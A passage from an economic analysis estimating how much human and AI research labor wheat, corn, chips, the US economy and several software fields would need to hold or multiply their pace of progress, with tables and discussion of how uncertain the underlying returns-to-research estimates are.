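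| Corn, seed research only | 9.9% | 2.7 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 760 | 199,000 | 1,480 |

Holding the present pace of progress for a decade takes between 1.4 and 2.7 times the present research effort, depending on the field. Using the chip figure for every field would give estimates that are wrong by less than half. For a tenfold speed-up, however, it would overestimate the research needed for wheat by a factor of 33 and underestimate it for corn by a factor of 22.

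The differences grow this way because a field that speeds up tenfold for ten years covers a hundred years of ordinary progress. The product m·T counts those years. If two fields have the same speed-up and the same deadline, the ratio of their required-effort factors is

exp(difference in d × m·T)

Research productivity falls faster in corn than in wheat, by 6.6 percentage points a year, so the ratio of the research labor corn needs to what wheat needs doubles with every 10.5 years of ordinary progress. The ratio is 1.9 after ten years, 3.7 after twenty, 7.2 after thirty, 52 after sixty and 735 after a hundred. A large speed-up widens the gap in the same way as a long horizon. Because corn's yearly fall is three times as steep as wheat's, doubling the pace of corn research for one decade takes the same 14.5-fold increase in research labor as doubling the pace of wheat research for three.

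The assumption that λ is 1 affects the size of the figures more than the comparison between fields. If λ were 0.75 in all four fields, the jump in effort needed for a tenfold speed-up would be about 2.2 times as large in each, and the ratios between fields would barely change.

Small errors in d, however, have a larger effect when the target is larger. Using the working paper's estimates for the economy would raise the tenfold figure from 1,600 to 2,000, but change the figure for holding the pace for a decade by only 2%. The wage adjustment in the online appendix by Bloom and colleagues lowers every yearly fall by one percentage point. This reduces the effort needed to hold any field's pace for ten years by about 10%, and the effort needed for a tenfold speed-up by 63%, so corn's figure drops from 199,000 to 73,000.

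### From factors to people

Suppose each field has 10,000 human researchers today and that number stays fixed. AI then has to supply any additional research labor the field needs. For example, the chip field would need the effort of 19,700 researchers to maintain its pace for ten years, so AI would supply the equivalent of 9,700 researchers.

But human workforces usually grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what might follow once AI can do the work of human researchers, estimates that total human research effort grows by at most 4% a year. At that rate, 10,000 researchers become 14,900 after ten years and 33,200 after thirty. The table shows how many AI researcher-equivalents each field would need at the end of the period.

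| Target | Human researchers | Wheat | US economy | Chips | Corn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold pace, 10 years | flat | 3,900 | 6,700 | 9,700 | 16,900 |
| Hold pace, 10 years | growing 4% a year | none | 1,700 | 4,800 | 12,000 |
| Hold pace, 30 years | flat | 16,900 | 36,200 | 66,900 | 185,000 |
| Hold pace, 30 years | growing 4% a year | none | 13,000 | 43,700 | 162,000 |
| Double pace, 10 years | flat | 28,700 | 45,500 | 67,900 | 135,000 |
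| Double pace, 10 years | growing 4% a year | 23,800 | 40,500 | 63,000 | 130,000 |
| Double pace, 30 years | flat | 135,000 | 417,000 | 1.17 million | 7.59 million |
| Double pace, 30 years | growing 4% a year | 112,000 | 393,000 | 1.15 million | 7.57 million |
| Tenfold pace, 10 years | flat | 2.7 million | 16 million | 90 million | 2 billion |

All these figures scale with the size of the field. The American economy employs far more than 10,000 researchers, so it would need proportionally more research labor.

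To hold the pace for ten years with a flat human workforce, AI would have to supply between 28% (wheat) and 63% (corn) of all research effort by the end. This would greatly change who does the research, but in every field the amount of AI labor is of the same order as the present human staff. A tenfold speed-up in corn would take the equivalent of two billion researchers, about a quarter of the world's population, in a field that began with 10,000 people. A figure that large suggests that adding labor alone cannot reach the target. It also extrapolates a β estimated from forty years of records to a century's worth of progress.

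If the number of human researchers grows 4% a year, there will be about 4,900 more of them by year ten, whatever the target. That covers three quarters of the economy's shortfall if the goal is to hold the pace, but only 11% if the goal is to double it. For a tenfold speed-up, this growth covers so little of the shortfall that the table omits it. It also can't supply the extra labor needed on day one, which in every field is 10,000 researcher-equivalents to double the pace and 90,000 for a tenfold speed-up.

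Human research labor will probably grow more slowly than 4% a year in the coming decades. Population growth, the long-run limit, is only about 1% a year and declining, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes. Growth in research employment has already slowed, according to slides that Bloom and colleagues presented in 2018. In the United States it fell from 3.2% a year between 1981 and 2002 to 2.1% between 2002 and 2014. It also fell from 3.7% to 3.1% in fifteen European Union countries and from 3.3% to 0.5% in Japan. If human research labor grew by 2.1% a year, AI would need to supply 4,300 researcher-equivalents to maintain the economy's growth rate for a decade, compared with 1,700 if it grew by 4%. With growth of 0.5%, AI would need to supply 6,100, nearly as many as with no human growth.

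A single rate for every field also hides large differences in how fast their workforces have been growing. Research effort has grown by 1.7% a year in wheat, 4.3% in the economy, 6.8% in chips and 7.8% in corn. If each field continued at its own rate for ten years, the AI labor needed to hold the pace would be:

- 2,100 researcher-equivalents in wheat
- 1,300 in the economy
- none in chips
- 5,100 in corn

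Wheat research now needs more AI labor than the economy as a whole, even though its productivity falls more slowly, because its human workforce has hardly grown. Chip research needs none because the industry's research effort has risen as fast as its research productivity has fallen. Its need for AI labor stays at zero only if companies keep expanding their research budgets by 6.8% a year, which would nearly double the number of researchers in the field in a decade.

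### Which pace to hold

"Holding the pace" here means keeping growth at its average rate over the past several decades. Corn yields were growing less than half as fast at the end of the forty-year record as at the start, so their latest pace is below that average. If growth slowed steadily, it fell from about 2% a year to about 0.9%, while the table uses the average of 1.4%.

Keeping corn at its slower growth rate of 0.9% a year would take much less AI labor. With a β of 7.2, research productivity would fall by about 6.4% a year instead of 9.9%. Holding that pace for ten years would take 1.9 times the present research effort, which means adding about 9,000 AI researcher-equivalents if the human workforce stays at 10,000. Returning corn to its average pace would take considerably more research labor than the table suggests, because research effort would first have to rise by about half.

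The same applies to wheat, whose yield growth nearly halved, and to a lesser extent to the economy. It makes no difference to the chip figures, because Bloom and colleagues assumed constant growth of 35%.

### Doubling output instead of holding a pace

For any target that multiplies a field's own pace, wheat needs the least research labor, followed by the economy, chips and corn. The order changes if the goal is to double output. Chips then need by far the least, about two years of current effort, compared with 150 years for the economy, 360 for wheat and nearly 1,500 for corn.

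With 10,000 researchers in each field, doubling output would take about 22,000 researcher-years in chips, 1.5 million in the economy, 3.6 million in wheat and 14.8 million in corn. If the human workforce stayed constant, finishing in ten years would require AI to supply an average of about 139,000 researcher-equivalents for the economy, 354,000 for wheat and 1.5 million for corn. In chips, the human researchers would finish in a little over two years without AI labor.

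The difference between chips and corn is nearly 700-fold, but much of it comes from how long a doubling takes in each field. Chips take two years of ordinary progress, while corn takes about fifty years at the average pace and wheat almost eighty. According to What's New Under the Sun, Iowa's farmers more than doubled their corn yields between 1963 and 2020, almost entirely by growing more than twice as many plants on each acre.

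If each field had to make the progress it usually makes in fifty years, wheat would need about 130 years of research at the current level of effort, the economy 230, chips 430 and corn 1,400. Corn would then need about eleven times as much research as wheat, and chips would again need the third-smallest amount.

Whether wheat or corn needs more research also depends on the size of the gain. A 10% increase in yield takes about 13 years of current effort in wheat and 10 in corn, because corn yields have been growing faster. But corn has a β of 7.2, compared with 3.7 for wheat, so the research it needs rises much more steeply as the gain gets larger. The two crops need the same amount of research for a gain of about 23%, and corn needs four times as much as wheat for a doubling.

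If all four fields had to grow by 2% a year for ten years, chips would end the decade needing only 6% of their present research effort. The economy would need 2.3 times its present effort, wheat 4.7 times and corn 6.1 times. Wheat moves up to third place because 2% is more than double its usual growth rate, so it needs extra research effort from the first day.

### The same labor in every field

The calculation can also run the other way, from the labor available to the speed-up it buys. Suppose each field could have 100 times its present effort by year ten, with effort rising on whatever path keeps the speed-up constant until then. The speed-up is the m that solves

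m · exp(m · d · 10) = 100

Ordinary algebra can't isolate m, but trial and error finds it quickly. The speed-up is 7.7 for wheat, 5.6 for the economy, 4.5 for chips and 3.4 for corn. The same hundredfold increase gives wheat about 2.3 times the speed-up it gives corn.

The fields differ by orders of magnitude in the labor they need to reach an ambitious target, but the same increase in labor speeds them up by only modestly different amounts. Both results come from the same formula, in which each further gain in speed takes much more labor once a field is already moving several times faster than usual. A field can therefore fall far short of the required labor and still get most of the speed-up.

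For AI research labor, the choice of question matters as much as the estimates. The amount of AI labor needed for a tenfold speed-up, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls "a century in a decade", varies enormously between fields. The speed-up that a given supply of AI labor would produce varies much less.

Estimating the number of AI systems needed to supply this labor requires a separate calculation, especially if AI can do only some of a researcher's tasks.

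### Why an average misleads

Using one average rate for all research, instead of a separate estimate for each field, causes little error when the target is to hold the present pace for a decade. For ambitious targets, it can badly underestimate the labor needed. The labor required for a speed-up rises exponentially with d, so a field where returns fall steeply adds far more to the total than a field where they fall gently subtracts.

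If returns to research fall by 3.3% a year in one field and 9.9% in another of equal size, the mean fall is 6.6%. At that mean rate, a tenfold speed-up for ten years would take about 7,400 times the present effort. But the two fields need 270 times and 199,000 times their present effort, which averages to about 100,000 times. Using the mean rate therefore underestimates the effort needed by a factor of almost 14.

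The size of the error has a simple formula. If two equal fields lie at the same distance h on either side of the mean rate, the true average requirement exceeds the requirement at the mean rate by a factor of

(exp(h·m·T) + exp(−h·m·T)) / 2

Here h is 3.3 percentage points. The factor is 1.05 for holding the pace over ten years, so using the mean rate underestimates the labor by about 5%. The factor is 1.23 for doubling the pace over ten years and 3.7 for doubling it over thirty. The error depends on the spread between the fields and on how many years of ordinary progress the target covers, and it would be zero if the fields were identical.

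If each field starts with 10,000 researchers, the two fields together need two billion for the tenfold speed-up, but using the mean rate gives an estimate of a little under 150 million. Nearly all of the two billion are for corn, since wheat needs only 2.7 million. If a planner supplied 150 million researchers and gave wheat its full share, corn would receive about 7% of the labor it needed. Despite that large shortage, corn would still progress at 7.6 times its usual pace for the decade, only about a quarter short of the goal.

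Published summaries make it easy to average the rates before applying the formula. In their 2018 slides, Bloom and colleagues sum up their crop results as a single fall of 5.5% a year, with a β of 4.8. That rate gives a required-effort factor of about 2,400 for a tenfold speed-up over ten years. The seed-only estimates for each crop give factors of about 300 for cotton, 4,500 for wheat, 14,800 for soybeans and 199,000 for corn, which average about 55,000. Part of the difference comes from the choice of estimates, since the four seed-only rates average 6.7%, which gives a factor of 7,900. The remaining sevenfold gap comes from averaging the rates first instead of averaging the factors.

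The estimate for the US economy also covers many fields, but Bloom and colleagues calculated it from total research effort and economy-wide productivity rather than by averaging across fields. It therefore applies to total growth, which could speed up even if some fields barely did, as long as researchers and AI systems worked mostly in the fields where progress took the least research labor. Making every field ten times faster could take much more than the 1,600-fold increase estimated for the economy as a whole.

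## How precisely do the data fix the returns in any one field?

The labor figures for wheat, corn, chips and the economy assume that each field's yearly fall in research productivity is known exactly. Erdil and colleagues tested how precisely historical records can determine the returns to research effort, r, in the American economy, a chess program and four other areas of software. For the economy, the standard error of r is a little under a quarter of its value, but this assumes that research effort affects progress at all, which the data barely establish. For linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, the highest plausible value of r is almost 13 times the lowest.

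### Dividing one growth rate by another

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort. American TFP grew by an average of 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. This is close to the 0.32 implied by the β of 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues published.

Dividing a field's rate of progress by the growth rate of its research effort gives r exactly only in steady growth. A field that stops hiring still advances for a while, so the division would make r infinite. The estimate can also be far off in less extreme cases. The invented field with a β of 3 and a λ of 1 has a true r of one third. Suppose it is progressing at 2% a year and its research effort also grows by 2% a year. That is too little hiring to sustain the pace, but progress slows only gradually. It averages 1.7% a year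 over the first decade, which gives an r of 0.85. Even a fifty-year record would give 0.61.

Erdil and colleagues found that for the ratio to be reliable outside steady growth, effort must never fall and λ must be large. Each year's research adds an amount proportional to S^λ to the running total A^β. If λ is large, the most recent and largest efforts make up nearly all of that total, so output tracks current effort. If λ is small, research from decades ago counts for almost as much as this year's, and the growth rates of output and effort can stay far apart for a long time.

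Economists still use the ratio when they have little other evidence. Cunningham and colleagues used it in September 2026 for research on AI itself, reasoning that past progress in algorithms had been smooth. They do not expect it to hold if AI begins to speed up its own development.

Bloom and colleagues estimated β with a method that doesn't require steady growth but depends on the rates of progress at the beginning and end of the record, which are noisy. Erdil and colleagues advise against the method in general, but they found that it worked well in the cases where Bloom and colleagues used it, with an error of only a few percent for the American economy.

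### The American economy

With yearly data, a statistician can use the timing of changes in effort and output as well as their averages. Erdil and colleagues used maximum likelihood for the economy, treating each year's progress as what the law of motion predicts plus a random disturbance. A computer then searches for the values of β, λ and the other constants that make the actual history most probable. Ordinary regression would be simpler, but it requires the logarithm of each period's growth, which is undefined when output falls, as American TFP did between 1976 and 1983.

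The best fit to the 66 yearly changes between 1948 and 2014 has a β of 5.4, a λ of 1.3 and an r of 0.245. Bootstrapping, which here meant refitting the law 100 times to resampled data, shows how far chance could have moved these numbers. The standard error was 2.5 for β and 0.8 for λ, so neither is precise. In six of the 100 runs λ was negative, which would mean that extra research slows progress. Without those six runs, the median r is 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056.

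The ratio of λ to β is estimated much more precisely than either λ or β because effort and output rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, the number of observations effectively available for separating λ from β is the total multiplied by one minus the square of the correlation. That factor is about 0.05 here, so the 66 observations are worth about three. The law has three unknown constants (θ, β and λ), and the random disturbance adds at least one more.

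The record also does not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on progress. If that were true, chance alone would produce data that favor an effect this strongly about 13% of the time, and statisticians usually want that figure below 5%. About 6% of the bootstrap runs give a negative λ, which is also above 5%. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data are only weak evidence that this measure of effort influences TFP at all, and that a similar criticism applies to the other fields that Bloom and colleagues studied.

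This is a serious objection to treating the estimates as measurements of what extra research would do, but it isn't evidence that research is useless. If λ were exactly zero, the United States could have cut its research to a fraction in 1948 and seen the same growth, which is very hard to believe. We would also expect a weak result from a real effect when effort rises so smoothly, or when spending on intellectual property is a poor measure of the effort that matters. But the belief that more research labor would raise American productivity has to rest on other evidence. Given that belief, an r of about a quarter is reasonably firm.

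### A chess program

Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, has a much more informative record. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, and Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed per day. For output, they used 255 measurements of computing efficiency, meaning how much less computation the program needs to play at a given strength. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers introduced a small neural network for judging positions, so the fitted law allows for occasional large increases.

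| | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| λ | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| r | 0.83 | 0.15 |

Here the data can separate λ from β, because the number of tests tracked the program's efficiency much less closely than American research tracked TFP. If effort had no effect, chance would produce such a good fit only about 0.4% of the time. As a further check, the law was fitted to the first 80% of the data and used to predict the rest. The version in which effort matters gave the later data about 16 times the probability that the version without effort did, a modest advantage for so many data points.

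The simple ratio, which is accurate only when growth is steady, does badly on the same record. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.825. Under the fitted constants, efficiency growth would settle at only about 19% a year if testing kept growing at 23%. The actual rate of 55% was far above that level, and the law of motion implies that it was slowing by about 17% a year.

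The better method also has weaknesses. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the ideas cause both the testing and the progress. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes effort for an unrelated reason, such as an unexpected grant, but Erdil and colleagues found nothing suitable. The estimates also differ substantially depending on whether the law represents luck as shared by all research done at one moment or as separate for each piece of research, and economic theory gives little guidance on which is right.

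### One measurement per field

For many technologies, the only available figure is the total improvement over a decade or two. A single total can't determine three constants, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian estimation. This method starts with a prior, a spread of values that seem plausible before anyone looks at the data, and then gives more weight to the values that fit the data better. They chose a vague prior, under which r has a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5.

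They applied it to four areas of software, including computer vision (recognizing objects in images), reinforcement learning (training programs by trial and error), and SAT solvers (programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions at once). For reinforcement learning, efficiency here means how few trials a program needs. In all four, they measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject.

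| Field | Period | Doubling time of efficiency | r from the simple ratio | Median r | 90% range of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

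A single observation narrows the range of r from three orders of magnitude to about one or less. But an r of 2 lies inside all four ranges, so the data are compatible with equal returns in every field. The low end of the range for linear programming is about the same as the estimate for the whole American economy.

The observations are rough. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers comes from the usual two-year doubling time of Moore's law and a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Some SAT problems became easier much faster than that, and some much more slowly. The vague prior also includes a guess at how fast each field would normally progress. When a field moves more slowly than this guess, the method tends to attribute part of the shortfall to low returns.

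λ remains almost unknown. Its median is between 1.3 and 2.1 in the four fields, but the 90% range for linear programming runs from 0.2 to 5.8, and the range for SAT solvers from 0.4 to 11.3.

All of these records end before 2025, and most end before 2020, so they describe research that people did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a newer estimate for the economy, also for 1930 to 2015, that revises β from 3.1 to 2.4. This would cut the effort needed for a tenfold speed-up over ten years from about 1,600 times the present level to about 520 times, but the effort needed to hold the pace would fall only from 1.7 times to 1.5 times.

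AI systems have since changed the theory of two of these software fields in ways a smooth law would not have predicted. In August 2026, each variable added to a 3-SAT problem, a standard form of SAT, still multiplied the best method's worst-case running time by about 1.307, and the latest improvement had been tiny, according to the record-tracking page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-discovered algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. In November, OpenAI solved what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization, one of them about algorithms for linear programming.

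However, measured efficiency may not have changed at all. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's SAT algorithm tries every possibility on any problem small enough to fit in a computer's memory. The algorithm would therefore count as an enormous jump in a law fitted to theoretical limits, but as no progress in one fitted to the speed of working solvers.

### From uncertain returns to uncertain labor

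In terms of r, the required-effort factor for holding a field's pace is exp(g·T/r). The table applies this formula to the four software fields over ten years, using the median r and both ends of its 90% range.

| Field | Growth of efficiency per year | Factor at the high end of r | Factor at the median | Factor at the low end of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 92% | 46 | 620 | 77,000 |
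| Reinforcement learning | 76% | 7.8 | 120 | 14 million |
| SAT solvers | 35% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 15 |
| Linear programming | 11% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 89 |

If linear programming had 10,000 human researchers and their number stayed constant, AI would have to supply about 4,300 researcher-equivalents by year ten at one end of the range and 876,000, about 200 times as many, at the other. For the same target, wheat and corn, the mildest and most severe of the four cases compared earlier, differ by only a factor of 1.9.

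Stockfish shows that the choice of method can matter as much as the shortage of data. Holding its pace for a decade would take about 10 times the present effort with the simple ratio and about 790 times with maximum likelihood. Even within the better method, moving r by one standard error in either direction gives anything from 280 to 3,500. (Effort here means tests, so these figures do not convert directly into programmers.)

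The effort needed in the American economy is far less sensitive to errors in r than the effort needed for Stockfish. Within one standard error of the economy's r of 0.251, holding the pace for ten years takes between 1.6 and 2.1 times the present effort. The economy's r is slightly less precise than Stockfish's in percentage terms, but the economy grows slowly, and r appears in an exponent with the rate of progress. If r is a tenth lower than estimated, the effort needed by year ten rises by 6% for the economy and doubles for Stockfish. For the same reason, the economy becomes much more sensitive to r when the target is ambitious. A tenfold speed-up over ten years, with λ at 1, would take about 1,000 times the present effort at one end of the same range of r and 14,000 times at the other.

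If a field is in steady growth, a planner can hold its pace without knowing r by expanding research as fast as before. In linear programming the number of authors grew by about 7% a year, which would double it in a decade. But a single total for twenty years isn't enough to tell whether progress was steady. Linear programming was already slowing down if r is at the low end of its range, and speeding up if r is at the high end. In the low case, another decade of 7% growth would not have held its pace.

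Even the favorable case, computer vision, is hard to sustain. The simple ratio implies that the number of authors grew by about 64% a year, or almost 600-fold in ten years. A young field can grow that fast from a small base, but it will soon run out of people to hire.

If the estimates for wheat, corn, chips and the economy all had the same percentage error as the economy's r, about 22%, wheat's yearly fall in research productivity would lie between 2.7% and 4.2%, and corn's between 8.1% and 12.7%. These ranges would still be narrowly separate at two standard errors. The economy, at 4.2% to 6.6%, would overlap with chips, at 5.6% to 8.8%. The evidence could then support a difference between wheat and corn, the mild and severe cases, but not a ranking of the economy and chips, which fall between them. Assuming equal errors understates the uncertainty for the crops, because their records are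 shorter.

### What not knowing λ does

Uncertainty about λ matters most when a field has to go faster, because making progress m times as fast requires immediately multiplying research effort by m^(1/λ). Most published estimates of λ are far below the 1 that Bloom and colleagues assumed.

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the existing estimates of λ in a meta-analysis and found an average of about 0.2. Economists call the duplication that keeps λ below 1 "stepping on toes". At 0.2, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by only 15%.

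*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) collects estimates for research labor from seven earlier studies. The estimates range from 0.10 to 0.85, and most are below 0.5. The paper uses 0.4 for its illustrations, which happens to be close to the value for Stockfish.

The table shows what these values imply for a field with 10,000 researchers. The last column applies them to the American economy, with research productivity falling by 5.1% a year at the usual pace.

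| λ | Jump in effort to double the pace | AI researcher-equivalents needed on day one | Jump for a tenfold pace | Economy: effort after ten years at double pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 10,000 | 10-fold | 5.5 times |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 30,000 | 100-fold | 11 times |
| 0.4 | 5.7-fold | 47,000 | 320-fold | 16 times |
| 0.2 | 32-fold | 310,000 | 100,000-fold | 89 times |

If λ is 0.2 instead of 1, doubling the pace takes 16 times as much labor. For the same target, the labor needed for wheat and corn differs by a factor of only 3.7. If λ varies between fields, it could easily reverse their order, and almost no field has a good enough record to show whether it does.

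The estimate of 0.2 may be too low for this purpose. Errors in measuring research effort make its effect look weaker than it is. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that measured research by labor, and in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique meant to separate the effect of research on progress from the effect of progress on research. Both findings suggest a λ above the average, at least for questions about labor. They also found some evidence of publication bias, a tendency for journals to favor certain results, which makes the average less reliable.

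Several of the estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues list come from studies that relate patents to research spending at particular companies or in particular industries, often over a few years. These estimates may therefore capture the short-run λ and understate what a gradual expansion would achieve.

If λ is lower than assumed, β has to be re-estimated too. The economy's β of 3.1 assumes a λ of 1. Combining it with a λ of 0.2 would imply that holding the pace for ten years takes about 13 times the present effort. Historically, effort growing by 4% or 5% a year kept TFP growing, though at a somewhat declining rate. With λ at 0.2 and r at its fitted value of about a quarter, β would be about 0.8. That combination is at least consistent with a companion meta-analysis, which, as Erdil and colleagues describe it, found only weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows. In such an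 economy, research would get harder quite slowly, but adding many researchers at once would accomplish little, so doubling the pace would require a large increase in effort, mainly at the start.

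## Would a different measure of effort or progress change the answer?

Fitting the law of motion to a field's records requires deciding which research counts as effort and how to measure progress. Other economists dispute several of the choices Bloom and colleagues made. Changing those choices usually alters the effort needed to hold a field's pace for a decade only modestly, but it can cut the effort needed for a tenfold speed-up by a factor of 40 to 100.

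### Seeds alone, or seeds and crop protection

Bloom and colleagues counted crop research both with and without crop protection. Neither count includes farm machinery or farm management, although these can affect yields.

The table gives the required-effort factors for ten years under each count, with λ at 1.

| Crop | Hold pace, seeds only | Hold pace, with crop protection | Tenfold pace, seeds only | Tenfold pace, with crop protection |
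|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 2.7 | 1.9 | 199,000 | 4,900 |
| Soybeans | 2.1 | 1.6 | 14,800 | 810 |
| Wheat | 1.8 | 1.4 | 4,500 | 270 |
| Cotton | 1.4 | 0.9 | 300 | 2.7 |

The result for cotton changes sign because seed research outpaced the acceleration in yields, while total research under the broad count did not. The two counts imply that seed research made up at most about 16% of the total in 1969. Most of the money went to crop protection, where effort less than doubled in forty years.

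The broad count is probably the better guide to yields, because they depend on both seed research and crop protection research. The line between the two is also somewhat arbitrary. Engineering a cotton plant to resist insects counts as seed research, while developing a spray that kills the same insects counts as crop protection. If companies moved researchers from sprays to seeds, the narrow count would grow a lot even if the broad count hardly changed.

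A smaller factor doesn't always mean less AI labor, because the broad count starts with more people. Suppose corn had 10,000 researchers working on seeds and another 10,000 on crop protection. Holding the pace for ten years would then take about 17,000 AI researcher-equivalents by either count. But a tenfold speed-up would take two billion by the narrow count and about 98 million by the broad one.

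Both counts compare each period's progress with research done at about the same time. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years and gradually loses its value. If effort has always grown at the same rate, a delay doesn't change β, because effort was growing as fast ten years ago as it is today. But a delay does change when AI labor is needed. If a new seed took ten years to reach farmers, AI labor added today couldn't affect yields within the decade. Because old knowledge loses its value, a field also needs some research just to stay where it is, for example when pests adapt to a pesticide.

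It is also unclear what to count in chip research, since much of it aims at goals such as energy efficiency instead of density. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, recalculated research effort using only companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment, excluding chip designers. Effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, or 10% a year. At that rate, maintaining the pace of progress for a decade would take 2.8 times the present effort instead of 2.0. The recalculation relies heavily on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that was still young in 1995, so part of the increase reflects one company's growth.

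### Improving old technologies or inventing new ones

A more basic objection is that studies of single fields miss the most important kind of progress. In *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, an essay for the OECD, Clancy (2023) summarizes Guzey and Rischel's argument that technology advances mainly when people invent new kinds of things. For example, people replaced horses with cars instead of breeding faster horses. On this view, each technology may get harder to improve while research as a whole stays as productive as ever.

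The choice of cases makes this objection more serious. Bloom and colleagues studied only well-documented fields, which, according to Nintil, ruled out lighting, a classic example of long-run progress. Choosing fields with forty years of good records favors mature technologies, because newer fields can't have records that long.

Bloom and colleagues answer with figures for the whole economy. They argue that even if all growth came from new products and none from improving existing ones, a constant number of researchers should produce constant growth unless inventing new products is getting harder. But research productivity across the economy has fallen steeply. Clancy adds the example of medicine, which has moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy to gene therapy, yet saving a year of life still takes more and more research.

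Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one remaining gap, which is that all the growth in research may have gone into improving existing products, while a small, constant group of researchers kept inventing new ones at a steady rate. If so, assigning AI labor to inventing new products could raise growth permanently, without increasing effort over time to sustain the higher rate. Bloom and colleagues think this division of research is unlikely because they know of no growth model in which the number of people doing such productive work stays fixed while the population grows.

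Guzey and Rischel also reject TFP as a measure of innovation. Clancy agrees that it has problems, citing work by Vollrath that attributes much of the slowdown since 2000 to causes such as higher spending on services and fewer people moving to new places. Even if none of the slowdown in TFP growth since the 1930s came from research, research productivity would still have fallen 4.3% a year, the rate at which effort rose. Holding the economy's pace for ten years would then take 1.5 times the present effort instead of 1.7 times, and a tenfold speed-up would take about 740 times instead of 1,600.

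### Bushels or percent

Clancy uses corn to explain another disagreement. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. That gain was 1.5% of the yield in 1980 and 1.0% in 2008. Someone who measures progress in percentages would conclude that research had become harder, while someone who measures it in bushels would see no change.

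This example has a β of 1 in the law of motion because growth per researcher fell by a factor of 1.5 while yields rose by the same factor. λ does not affect the result, since research effort did not change.

If the goal is another 1.5 bushels every year, the field needs no extra effort and no AI labor. Keeping growth at 1.0% a year instead requires 1% more effort each year, so in a field with 10,000 human researchers, AI would have to supply about 1,050 researcher-equivalents by year ten. For a field of the same size, the estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply 16,900 researcher-equivalents if effort counts only research on corn seeds, or 8,600 if it also includes crop protection.

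Most of that gap comes from the measure of effort. Clancy describes all agricultural research, which was flat, and warns that the real calculations are less simple. Bloom and colleagues count research on corn, which rose 5.3-fold by the broad measure and 23-fold by the narrow one between 1969 and 2009. Their figures imply that the yearly gain in bushels shrank by about a quarter. By these counts, corn research got harder even when progress is measured in bushels, because the gain per researcher fell about 7-fold by the broad measure and 30-fold by the narrow one.

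For any field, the yearly gain is A times g, which the law of motion gives as θ · A^(1−β) · S^λ. Keeping that gain constant while output grows from A0 to A1 requires multiplying effort by

(A1/A0)^((β−1)/λ)

A gain m times as large requires m^(1/λ) times as much effort, as it does for percentage targets. The table compares the two kinds of target after ten years, with λ = 1.

| Field | Same percentage each year | Same amount each year | Ten times the percentage | Ten times the amount |
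|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1.4 | 1.3 | 270 | 56 |
| US economy | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1,600 | 77 |
| Computer chips | 2.0 | 0.3 | 9,000 | 0.6 |
| Corn, seed research only | 2.7 | 2.2 | 199,000 | 2,100 |

Measuring progress in absolute amounts rather than percentages makes little difference to the effort needed to hold the pace in wheat, but it cuts the effort needed for a tenfold speed-up in corn by a factor of more than 90. This is partly because the target is lower. Ten years at ten times the usual gain in bushels would raise corn yields 2.4-fold, compared with 4-fold at ten times the usual percentage gain. In chips, effort would first jump tenfold and then fall below today's level, because adding a fixed number of transistors gets easier as chips become denser.

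Growth economists use percentages because they want to explain why incomes have grown by a fairly steady percentage for more than a century. In their models, steady percentage growth in technology produces steady percentage growth in income. Bloom and colleagues therefore define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed proportion. They note that patent statistics for most of the twentieth century fit this view.

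The standard is also less demanding than it looks, because research effort can stay constant while equipment improves. In Clancy's example, an industry employs 500 scientists in both 1950 and 2000 and its measured effort stays the same, but it spends four times as much on equipment in 2000.

Even so, measuring progress against exponential growth is a choice. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on the paper, accepts that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve but asks why it should be the benchmark.

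Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in absolute amounts rather than percentages, partly because the highest national life expectancy for women has risen by about 2.4 years per decade since 1840. Research productivity in medicine still fell, so the decline does not depend entirely on measuring progress in percentages.

The right measure of progress for estimating AI labor needs depends on the goal. A government that wants to feed a fixed number of additional people each year can measure progress in bushels, but one that wants incomes to keep growing by 2% a year has to measure it in percentage growth.

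### Are newer researchers less able?

Weaker recruits earn less, so they already count for less in research budgets. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) explains why dividing those budgets by an average wage undoes this correction.

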